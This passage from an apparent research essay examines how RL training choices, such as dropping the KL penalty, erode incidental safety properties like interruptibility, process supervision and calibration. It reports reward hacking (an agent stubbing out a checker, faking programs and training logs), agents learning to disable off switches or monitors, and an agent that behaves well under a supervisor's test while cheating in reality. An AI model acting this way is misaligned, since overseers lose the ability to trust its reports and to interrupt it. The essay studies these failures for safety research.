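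| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 1 in 1,000,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 96% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because the penalty grows slowly with rarity. Turning a one-in-a-million action into a near certainty adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of KL divergence. At β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is 1.38, more than the reward of 1, but at β = 0.05 it is 0.69, less than the reward. An action a thousand times rarer would add only another 6.9 nats. Since 0.05 is an ordinary setting, the penalty in common use cannot prevent a rare exploit with a large reward advantage.

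In practice, this often doesn't happen because, by chance, the run never samples the action. A run of 500 updates with 256 replies each draws 128,000 replies, and the chance that any of them contains a one-in-a-million action is about 12 percent. On-policy training gives this protection even when β is zero, but the protection weakens as runs get longer.

The slow growth also means that the penalty does little to protect good habits. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how models that lose reward for wrong answers and may decline to answer can collapse into declining everything. If the reference model answers 99 percent of the time, a complete collapse produces a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.23 of a point of reward. The paper finds that, for realistic models, the β needed to make collapse unattractive is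 above the usual range of 0.001 to 0.05. It also finds that the penalty cannot easily reverse the collapse, because the gradients from the reward and the penalty both shrink as the probability of answering approaches zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety habit such as asking before deleting files. If the reference model asks 99 percent of the time, a policy that never asks has the same divergence of 4.6 nats. The divergence would be infinite if developers used the reverse order, D(π_ref‖π), because the policy never does something the reference model does. The standard penalty uses D(π‖π_ref), which developers can conveniently estimate from the policy's own replies. This penalty is large for new behaviour the reference model would never show, but small for losing behaviour the reference model nearly always shows.

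Even a strong penalty constrains the policy less and less if developers keep replacing the reference model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers training in rounds, where each round uses the previous round's solution as its reference. The exponents then add up, so 20 rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. In the example above, the probability of the odd action would still be below three in a million after the first round, but would reach 99.8 percent after the twentieth.

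### Closeness in wording and closeness in plans

The earlier objection that the penalty compares texts and not outcomes is right, but a small divergence between texts still limits how much plans can change. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* splits the total divergence into the shift in the agent's choice of next state and the shift in its wording given that choice. Neither part can be negative, so the shift in choices never exceeds the total. If the total is 0.1 nats, for example, a plan that the reference model picks 5 percent of the time can rise to at most about 17 percent.

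The trouble is that a policy can spend its whole divergence on either part, and plans are cheap. Making that 5 percent plan nearly certain costs 3 nats. A reply of 1,000 tokens whose wording shifts by 0.01 nats per token costs 10 nats, even if a reader would barely notice the difference. The penalty can therefore charge three times as much for a change of style as for a change from repairing a program to tampering with its tests. (The charge for style also falls on the text in which a model reasons, so dropping the penalty frees that text to change.)

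The KL penalty is still useful because it favours familiar behaviour when rewards are close. Much of an assistant's predictability depends on choices that barely affect the reward, such as whether it explains a risky step or leaves unrelated files alone.

### From a feedback controller to zero

When Daniel Ziegler and colleagues first applied RLHF to language models, in 2019, they treated the divergence as a budget. They chose a target and let a controller adjust β after every step, as Lambert describes:

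$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

Here D_t is the measured divergence from the reference model. If it is 20 percent or more above the target, β rises by 2 percent, so 35 such steps double it. When the divergence is too low, β falls at the same rate. Researchers liked adjusting β this way because runs with different random seeds finished at about the same distance from the reference model and could be compared fairly.

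This design had a safety advantage over a fixed β, because a budget limits behaviour however large the reward is. If the divergence on some prompt is held to 1 nat, an action that starts with a one-in-a-million probability cannot rise above about 10 percent. The controller targeted the average divergence across prompts, though, so individual prompts could exceed the budget. Developers later returned to a small constant β, mostly because it is simpler, and so lost some of this protection before anyone set β to zero. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, dropped the controller in a rewrite.

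OpenAI responded differently to lost performance when it developed InstructGPT in 2022. As a side effect, RLHF had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks. The developers added a term to the objective, alongside the KL penalty, that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Lambert notes that they did this to repair the benchmark scores.

Developers began dropping the KL penalty when they moved from learned reward models to rewarding answers that a program can check. Lambert lists what the main open recipes did in *Q&A 3*, a set of replies to questions about his course. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that popularised RLVR in early 2025, kept a KL term in its objective. Open-Reasoner-Zero, Mistral's Magistral and Skywork OR-1, also from 2025, trained with β at zero. DAPO, an open recipe from the same year that many later projects copied,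 removed the penalty so that the model could explore more freely in long chains of reasoning.

In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published the training recipe for a model with 744 billion parameters. Its reasoning stage started from an existing GRPO-style method that included a KL term, and *GLM-5* (2026) explains why the term was dropped: "we remove the KL regularization term to accelerate RL improvement". (The GLM-5 loss includes a β, set to 2, but it defines how far the probabilities computed by the training and text-generating software may disagree.) According to Lambert, the report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never mentions KL in its RL objective. He calls this "quiet omission" the default at the frontier, and in his lecture he makes the stronger claim that K3's recipe has no penalty and no reference model. An omission is weaker evidence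 than a coefficient explicitly set to zero, but a developer who relied on the penalty would probably have described it.

GLM-5 also shows what can replace the penalty. Training in several stages, each with its own goal, had eroded skills from earlier stages. The developers therefore added a final distillation stage, in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The model writes replies, and each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for that token and the model's own. Averaged over the model's replies, this advantage equals the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so this stage pulls the model towards fixed earlier models much as a KL penalty does.

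The replacement does less for safety, though. The prompts come from the teachers' own RL training sets, and most of the teachers were themselves trained with RL for capability or style. The stage therefore restores what the developers set out to train. No teacher restores a cautious habit that appears only on other kinds of prompts and that the first RL stage had already removed.

### TMax: a small penalty tried and rejected

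Most of these recipes include a choice without results for the alternative, but Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried both options in *TMAX* and reported the result. They trained small models to operate a computer by typing commands, using 500 updates with 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks. Lambert is one of the researchers, so his account of the project in the lecture is first-hand but not independent.

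Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. The first version of the paper reports that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but led to lower overall reward than training without it. The final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0. The comparison is a single sentence with no curve or numbers, so we don't know the size of the trade-off.

The team had other ways to limit the damage. They switched to a method that ignores tokens on which the training and sampling policies differ too much, calculated the model's last layer at higher precision, and sampled more attempts per task. They also saved and tested the model every 100 updates and kept the version that did best on a benchmark. Ai2's *tmax 9b* (2026), the published description of the nine-billion-parameter model, lists "KL Beta: 0.0" and states that the released version comes from update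 200. A collapse after update 300 does a developer little harm if the released model dates from update 200, so choosing among checkpoints removed much of the reason to accept lower performance in exchange for the penalty's stability.

As far as the paper shows, the team did not consider whether the penalty affected how the model solved its tasks. In the paper's first version, a light check of the finished model found tricks that the original model had not shown on the same benchmark. In two runs, the finished model replaced part of a checker with code that did nothing. In others, it faked the image-recognition program it was supposed to train and invented training logs, or wrote a stand-in that printed the version number expected of a graphics program. The revised paper, which describes a retrained model, reports a run in which the model called its own solution cheating, noticed that the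 instructions did not forbid it, and submitted it.

There were only a handful of these attempts and all scored zero, so they do not show that β = 0 caused reward hacking. RL for terminal tasks could have produced the same tricks with a small penalty, and the table above suggests it would have if the tricks had earned reward during training. The case does show that the developers chose β by comparing reward and collapse, then checked for reward hacking afterwards, on the model trained without the penalty.

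### The reason developers give

Developers could reasonably argue for removing the penalty because an answer key, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. Lambert agreed when a viewer suggested this explanation. He added that, while developing Tülu 3, his team had seen RLVR change behaviour selectively, for example by improving mathematics without making the model worse at unrelated tasks.

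The penalty's formula also has a drawback. Suppose the one-in-a-million reply is a correct proof that the reference model almost never finds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 2 percent of the time, the same rate as for the odd action. The formula uses only a reply's original probability and its reward, so a brilliant solution and an exploit that match on both are equally likely under the optimal policy. The penalty protects against surprising bad behaviour only by discouraging surprising behaviour in general. This is why DAPO's developers, who wanted long chains of reasoning unlike anything in the reference model's usual output, saw the penalty as an obstacle.

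This makes the KL penalty's safety benefit unusually vulnerable. If a method's safety benefit and performance loss were separate effects, the benefit might survive if someone found a version of the method with a smaller loss. With the KL penalty, the restraint on the model and the performance loss are the same effect, at least for rare replies with high rewards. Any developer who wants a model to discover new solutions therefore has a reason to weaken the penalty.

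The claim that checkable rewards need less protection holds for arithmetic but is less reliable for agents. The revised version of *TMAX* includes an audit in which another language model flagged 76.4 percent of the training tasks for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 percent for an answer visible in the files the agent starts with. The team used these results to repair the tasks. A language model's verdicts are uncertain, but if the audit is roughly right, most of the original checks were approximations too, and an agent could pass them without solving the task. GLM-5's reasoning stage also took some of its right-or-wrong rewards from judge models instead of answer keys.

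Verifiable rewards therefore remove only part of the original reason for the penalty. A reward counts as "verifiable" because of how it is calculated, regardless of how well the check matches what the developer wanted. If the test suite is weak, the old argument for staying near the reference model still applies, although a β of 0.05 would do little to prevent an exploit that earns full marks.

### Where the penalty still helps

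Some studies do find that removing the KL penalty lowers performance. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions that combine text and images. They compared GRPO with the penalty, without it, and with a penalty whose strength depends on the question, and scored each version on two tests of visual mathematics.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
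|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a fixed penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO with an adaptive penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The fixed penalty removed more than half of the gain on MathVista. Nearly all of that loss came from questions on statistical reasoning, where the model scored 78.1 without the penalty and 69.4 with it. On the other three types of question that Hong and colleagues list, the two models scored within a point of each other. The penalised run was steadier during training and did better on general image-understanding tests. The unpenalised run improved quickly but later got worse on MathVista as well, which Hong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Their results come from one small model, so the exact differences may not carry over to others.

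The adaptive version did best of all, which seems to show that developers can have both restraint and performance. It works by reducing the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. If d is the share of sampled answers that are wrong, correct answers carry a penalty of β multiplied by

$$f(d) = 1 - e^{\,e\,(d-1)}.$$

Hong and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and applied the full KL penalty to every wrong answer. When four answers were wrong, the correct ones received about 74 percent of the full penalty, and when seven were wrong, the single correct one received about 29 percent.

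The adaptive penalty is a sensible way to encourage discoveries, but it removes restraint from the cases that matter most for safety. The formula handles an exploit that beats the checker on a task where honest attempts usually fail the same way as a rare correct answer to a hard question, so it would penalize the exploit less than the fixed penalty would. A recipe can therefore keep a KL penalty, improve its scores and preserve general knowledge, yet lose much of the protection against surprising solutions, and someone checking only whether β is above zero would miss the loss.

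The best case for the penalty comes from agents that use graphical interfaces. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded sequences of actions in websites and phone apps. At each step, the reward depends on whether the model's action matches the recorded one. There may be several good ways to open a settings page, but all except the recorded one count as mistakes, a problem the paper calls partial verifiability. As training pushes the model away from these other good actions, its score on the recordings becomes a poor guide to whether it can complete real tasks.

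Yang and colleagues argue, based on theoretical analysis and experiments, that a moderate KL penalty is critical for keeping the two aligned. Their complete recipe raised task completion on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, by 15.6 percentage points for a four-billion-parameter model and by 12.2 for an eight-billion-parameter model. Those gains also reflect new training data and a different supervised stage, so they do not measure the penalty's own contribution. The researchers acknowledge that dropping the penalty often helps in standard RLVR and present their setting as an exception.

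This kind of predictability is close to what people concerned with safety want, because it lets us learn something about behaviour in use from tests before release. Developers kept the penalty here because it also helped the agents finish more tasks. If someone built a checker that recognised every valid action, the main reason for keeping the penalty would disappear, as it did in mathematics when answer keys replaced reward models.

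### What the choices show, and where the record stops

Developers kept the penalty where a faulty reward would otherwise damage the result, and weakened or removed it where it slowed improvement. They cited faster learning, freer exploration and higher reward. In the removals described here, no developers complained that predictable behaviour was undesirable, and none reported testing whether it had suffered. This is what one would expect if predictable behaviour were a side effect that lasts only while developers have other reasons to keep the penalty.

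This evidence is limited because Lambert's list contains prominent open recipes, most of them for reasoning or agents, and isn't a random sample of all post-training. Developers also copy from each other, so six recipes with β = 0 aren't six independent experiments. It is also easier to show that developers dropped the penalty than that its benefit was lost. A model trained with β = 0 still starts from human text, learns from its own samples, and usually has some limit on each update. In his lecture, Lambert shows an open run without the penalty in which the measured divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing, and he considers this healthy. Finding out how much such a run changes a model's safety behaviour requires testing that behaviour.

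The developers of that open run also logged the model's divergence from the reference model, even though nothing in training depended on it. A penalty restrains a model but lowers its reward, whereas measuring divergence takes only the computing time needed to score some of the replies with the reference model. The total would still combine changes in wording with changes in plans, so developers could use it to detect that something has changed, but not to identify what.

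Closed laboratories do not publish the KL settings for the most capable models, so the public record covers only open models, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same selection has already happened at closed laboratories. An evaluator with access could ask for β, the penalty's coefficient, but it would be hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, which reference model was used, how often the developers replaced it, and whether the penalty applied equally to every reply.

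## Comparing earlier benefits that depended on the training method

Developers can drop the KL penalty by setting one coefficient to zero, but they have also replaced whole training methods, including some with safety properties that researchers had already described. An agent trained with one algorithm would not learn to avoid its off switch, reward models trained on human judgements of each step favoured sound reasoning, and the standard pretraining loss produced well-calibrated probabilities.

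### Interruptibility

A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns that going outside earns 0.5 on average, it will stay indoors, even though its designers cared more about the outside boxes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this example to introduce a more serious worry, that an agent may learn to disable its off switch because shutdowns reduce its reward.

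"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning algorithm as safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions with others, such as standing still. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how the algorithm estimates future reward.

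Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard RL algorithms, both keep a table Q(s, a) of the total future reward they expect after action a in situation s. After each step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here r is the reward just received, s' is the new situation and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the robot doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced it. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 1 in any weather, but Sarsa's is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so Sarsa's estimate settles near 0.5 and the robot prefers to sort boxes.

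Q-learning takes the maximum so that it can learn the best policy while following another, for example one that explores at random. Its ability to learn the same policy despite interruptions is therefore an incidental benefit. Sarsa needs a small change, and Orseau and Armstrong call the modified version Safe-Sarsa. When a person forces an action, the target instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Their proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can reach every situation from every other and tries every action infinitely often. Interruptions must leave room for that exploration, so their probability can approach 1 only gradually. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets the same kind of condition for Q-learning.

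*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with neural networks in small grid-based games. In one game, the agent has to cross a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route to press a button. A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

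Rainbow's result depended on two choices in the code. When the interruption changed the agent's move from "left" to "up", the update had to use "up", the move that took place. This required a small change to the program. Leike and colleagues also switched off multi-step returns, one of Rainbow's usual enhancements. Multi-step returns add up the rewards received over several steps before relying on estimates of future reward. They report that with three-step returns, the agent behaves partly like an on-policy learner. This feature, which developers had added for performance, would have weakened the safety property.

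The same property that makes an agent disregard interference with its actions also makes it disregard damage to itself, as another of their games shows. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, but 90 percent of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it updated its value estimates as if it would act perfectly afterwards. With Sarsa's update rule in place of Q-learning's, the same system learned to walk around the flask.

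Whether an algorithm learns the unsafe behaviour depends on whether the quantity it optimises includes the effect of altering its actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that on-policy learning, which had looked like the cause, is not enough to produce the behaviour. The paper's "Virtual Sarsa" applies the repair described above to any altered action, and it learns as if nobody altered its actions even though it is on-policy.

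In one of their experiments, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3. In 10 percent of episodes, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose. The last column below shows the average reward calculated from these rules.

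| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

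Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and favour the variants that earn more. In all 100 of Langlois and Everitt's training runs, this method produced an agent that behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see them fail. A developer choosing by average reward would pick evolution strategies and get the one agent that deceives the supervisor. This is active loss, because the safety property itself lowers the score.

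In 2021, according to Langlois and Everitt, methods that maximise reward directly were relatively rare because they ignore the structure of the problem and so have more difficulty learning. Language models changed this trade-off, because a policy gradient can adjust a pretrained model's probabilities directly, without first learning the value of each possible token. PPO and GRPO both work this way. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

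Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a task under a faulty monitor. Four attempts disable the monitor and succeed, each earning a reward of 1. The other four leave it running. Two of these also succeed, and two earn nothing because the monitor stops them. The mean reward is 0.75, so under GRPO each attempt that disabled the monitor is 0.25 above average, while the others are on average 0.25 below. The update makes disabling the monitor more likely, even though the reward has no term for it. Developers could discard the stopped attempts, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, if people mainly stop attempts that are going badly, discarding those attempts will make a risky approach look better than it is.

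Q-learning's guarantee about interruption disappeared when the training method changed, but language-model agents do not necessarily resist interruption. In the many training runs that contain no interruptions, the reward neither encourages nor discourages resistance, so the agent's response comes from human text and from training to follow instructions. Researchers tested Q-learning's property in small simulated worlds, and no measurement shows that a deployed product became worse, so the loss concerns what researchers can prove about a training method.

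### Process supervision

A reward model can assess either only the final answer or every step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the whole solution. It defines a process reward model as one that estimates whether step t is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Training with step-by-step judgements is called process supervision.

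In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising only the outcome with supervising each step on school mathematics. Supervising only the outcome gave about the same rate of wrong final answers with less labelling, but the approaches differed in the quality of the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the team's best systems reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from 14.0 percent for the previous best. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have missed most of this. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) recounts that the team also found that reward models trained only on outcomes can learn to approximate step-by-step feedback. This was an early sign of a substitute for step-by-step supervision that needs less labelling.

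In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Selecting among them with a process reward model trained on these labels gave the right answer on 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

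An alignment tax is the performance developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance. They considered it safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. They hoped developers would adopt it for its performance and get the safety as a side effect. They also wrote that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

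The experiment used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Unlike RL, this method has a built-in limit on how far it can shift the distribution of solutions from the original model's. Choosing the best of 1,860 shifts it by at most about 6.5 nats, which limits how far the choice can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek had tried process supervision in RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores the end of each step, and argues that a single reward at the end of the output may not be sufficient or efficient for complex problems. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The company gave three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning; automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale; and a learned reward model encourages reward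 hacking and takes extra resources to retrain. R1's reasoning stage instead rewarded correct final answers, correct formatting and consistent language.

The negative alignment tax therefore appeared in only one of the two uses. Step labels made a reward model better at choosing among solutions, but for large-scale RL on checkable problems, an answer key cost less and was harder for the model to exploit. Once developers had that substitute, they could improve capability without the safety advantage of step labels.

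Automating the labels lowers their cost but changes what they measure. In a common technique, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is marked good if enough attempts reach the right answer. A step with an error is therefore marked good if the model usually corrects the error later. A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict whether a step will lead to the right answer, so training no longer depends on the human endorsement that Lightman and colleagues valued.

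Feedback on individual steps has since returned in other forms. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) compares the sequence of reasoning activities in a model's solution with a teacher model's. It lowers the reward for missing or redundant activities and combines the result into a single score. Two 2026 recipes described earlier, GUI-Libra and GLM-5, also give feedback on individual actions or tokens.

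So at least some agent recipes reward individual steps again, though two examples cannot show how common this is. In both, the reward measures agreement with a recording or with an earlier model. That may make an agent more predictable, but no person has judged whether the reasoning behind its actions is sound. Someone who checks a recipe only for "step-level rewards" could wrongly assume that it also has the benefit.

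### Calibration

Pretraining uses a loss that makes honest probabilities optimal. If an event has a true chance p and the model gives it probability q, the expected log-loss is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at q = p. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.61 and a forecast of 95 percent has one of 0.93. Nobody chose this loss to make models honest about uncertainty. It is the standard way to fit a probability distribution to data.

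Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the effect carries over to whole responses. They multiply the probability of every response that the model gives more than some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the gap between the total probability the model gives these responses and their actual frequency. If there is a gap, some other value of s lowers the loss, so training that can make such simple adjustments should shrink the gap. The result covers one threshold at a time and is weaker than full calibration.

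A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but its probabilities help by showing which answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The evidence from trained models is mostly consistent with a link between log-loss and calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models answering without a chain of thought are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even with a billion parameters or fewer. It also compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version trained to imitate worked answers, both trained with log-loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through DPO. The third version was significantly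 miscalibrated. Because the three versions share a lineage, this comparison points more directly to the change of loss than a comparison of unrelated models would.

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers before and after RL, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the plot to contrast well-calibrated base models with post-trained ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports better calibration in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, but this comparison cannot show what RL does to a given model, because the two generations differ in size, data and post-training. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5.

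RLVR removes the incentive for a model to be honest about what it doesn't know. A right-or-wrong reward averages 0.2 for a guess with a 20 percent chance of being correct and is zero for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so selecting between runs on these benchmarks favors guessing too. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance on each of the rest scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and 68 on average if it guesses.

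Researchers measure the damage with expected calibration error, as defined in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model says 90 percent every time and is right 70 percent of the time, the error is 0.2. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

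Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence q, and earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, which, like log-loss, is best on average when the forecast is honest. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

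$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. When it reports confidence this way, it scores highest on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being correct scores 0.04 on average if the model reports 20 percent confidence, and −0.60 if it reports 100 percent.

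Log-loss would fail here too, because a model could earn a reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. That is more than the expected reward for an honest answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and six other datasets.

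| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and halved it on the other datasets. The ordinary reward made calibration worse on the other datasets but improved it on the training task, probably because the model's accuracy rose closer to its confidence, which had been far too high. The stated confidence of the model trained with the ordinary reward was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, on either the training task or the other datasets.

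It is only loosely right to say that the Brier term restored calibration. The base model's error was 0.53, so for written confidence, the Brier term created a property that the base model never had. Log-loss calibrates the probabilities a model assigns to text, which are different from the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. A base model can therefore have good internal probabilities and write poor percentages.

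*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) repeated the comparison with a three-billion-parameter model. On one part of the test set, a correctness-only reward gave 62.7 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.36. Subtracting the Brier score from that reward gave 63.2 percent and 0.04. The published figures imply that the model trained on correctness alone had an average stated confidence of about 99 percent on that part, and about 97 percent on another part where it got only 42.5 percent right.

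In the same comparison, rewarding only the Brier score produced a calibration error of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero, because the model had learned to give wrong answers and report almost no confidence in them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows how a similar failure begins in a method that treats agreement among a model's own attempts as its confidence. If eight attempts give eight different answers and one is right, the implied confidence is zero for all of them because none agree. That is correct for the seven wrong answers but too low for the right one, so the right answer gets the lowest reward in the group unless a separate reward for correctness outweighs this effect.

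Combining the two rewards also takes care. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which extends the approach to agents that use tools, points out that under Damani and colleagues' formula, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. If the Brier term is reduced to a third of its weight, every correct answer earns at least two thirds of a point, and wrong answers still earn at most 0.

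Other researchers reward abstention directly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model earns a reward of 1 for answering correctly or for saying it is unsure. A model could collect the full reward by always declining, but on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the trained model declined only 27.5 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 49.4 to 60.9 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

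These remedies are easy to adopt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the Brier term as a drop-in replacement for the binary reward. But a developer who looks only at accuracy on the training task would still reject it, because it lowers accuracy from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. Abstention lowers the score more. A model that answers 72.5 percent of the GPQA questions with 60.9 percent accuracy gets about 44 percent of all the questions right, which is less than it got when it guessed instead of abstaining.

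*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee from a calibration reward assumes perfect optimisation and questions like those in training, and recommends checking calibration separately on held-out data. The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is a good reason to do so.

### What the cases share

In all three cases, a specific part of the method produced the benefit: the maximum in Q-learning's target, the human label on each step, and the log-loss. Developers replaced that part for reasons unrelated to the benefit, and the new method did better on what they were measuring. The broad type of method was a poor guide to whether the benefit would survive. On-policy algorithms may or may not be indifferent to interruption, step-level rewards may or may not involve human judgement, and a model can become better calibrated through RL if the reward includes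 the right term.

Two of the cases can be repaired with small changes. Safe-Sarsa changes which action is used in the update, and the Brier term adds one expression to the reward. Neither change raises the score that developers usually compare, so developers have to want the restored benefit for its own sake. Process supervision is harder to repair because its benefit depends on human judgement, which is still expensive.

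The evidence is strongest for calibration, the only benefit for which measurements compare the same model under the old and new training objectives. For interruptibility, the evidence of a loss is mostly theoretical, and for process supervision, it comes largely from one company's account of what failed.

Three chosen cases also cannot show how often incidental benefits disappear. They are known because safety researchers had written about the property and the method later changed, so losses are much easier to find than survivals. Few people would comment on a benefit that lasted through every change of method. For example, on-policy sampling carried over from PPO to GRPO and into most current recipes, along with its tendency to keep the model close to its starting point. Estimating the rate would require a list of incidental benefits made before the methods changed, and nobody appears to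 have made one.

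## Testing whether the benefit is tied to stability or sample efficiency

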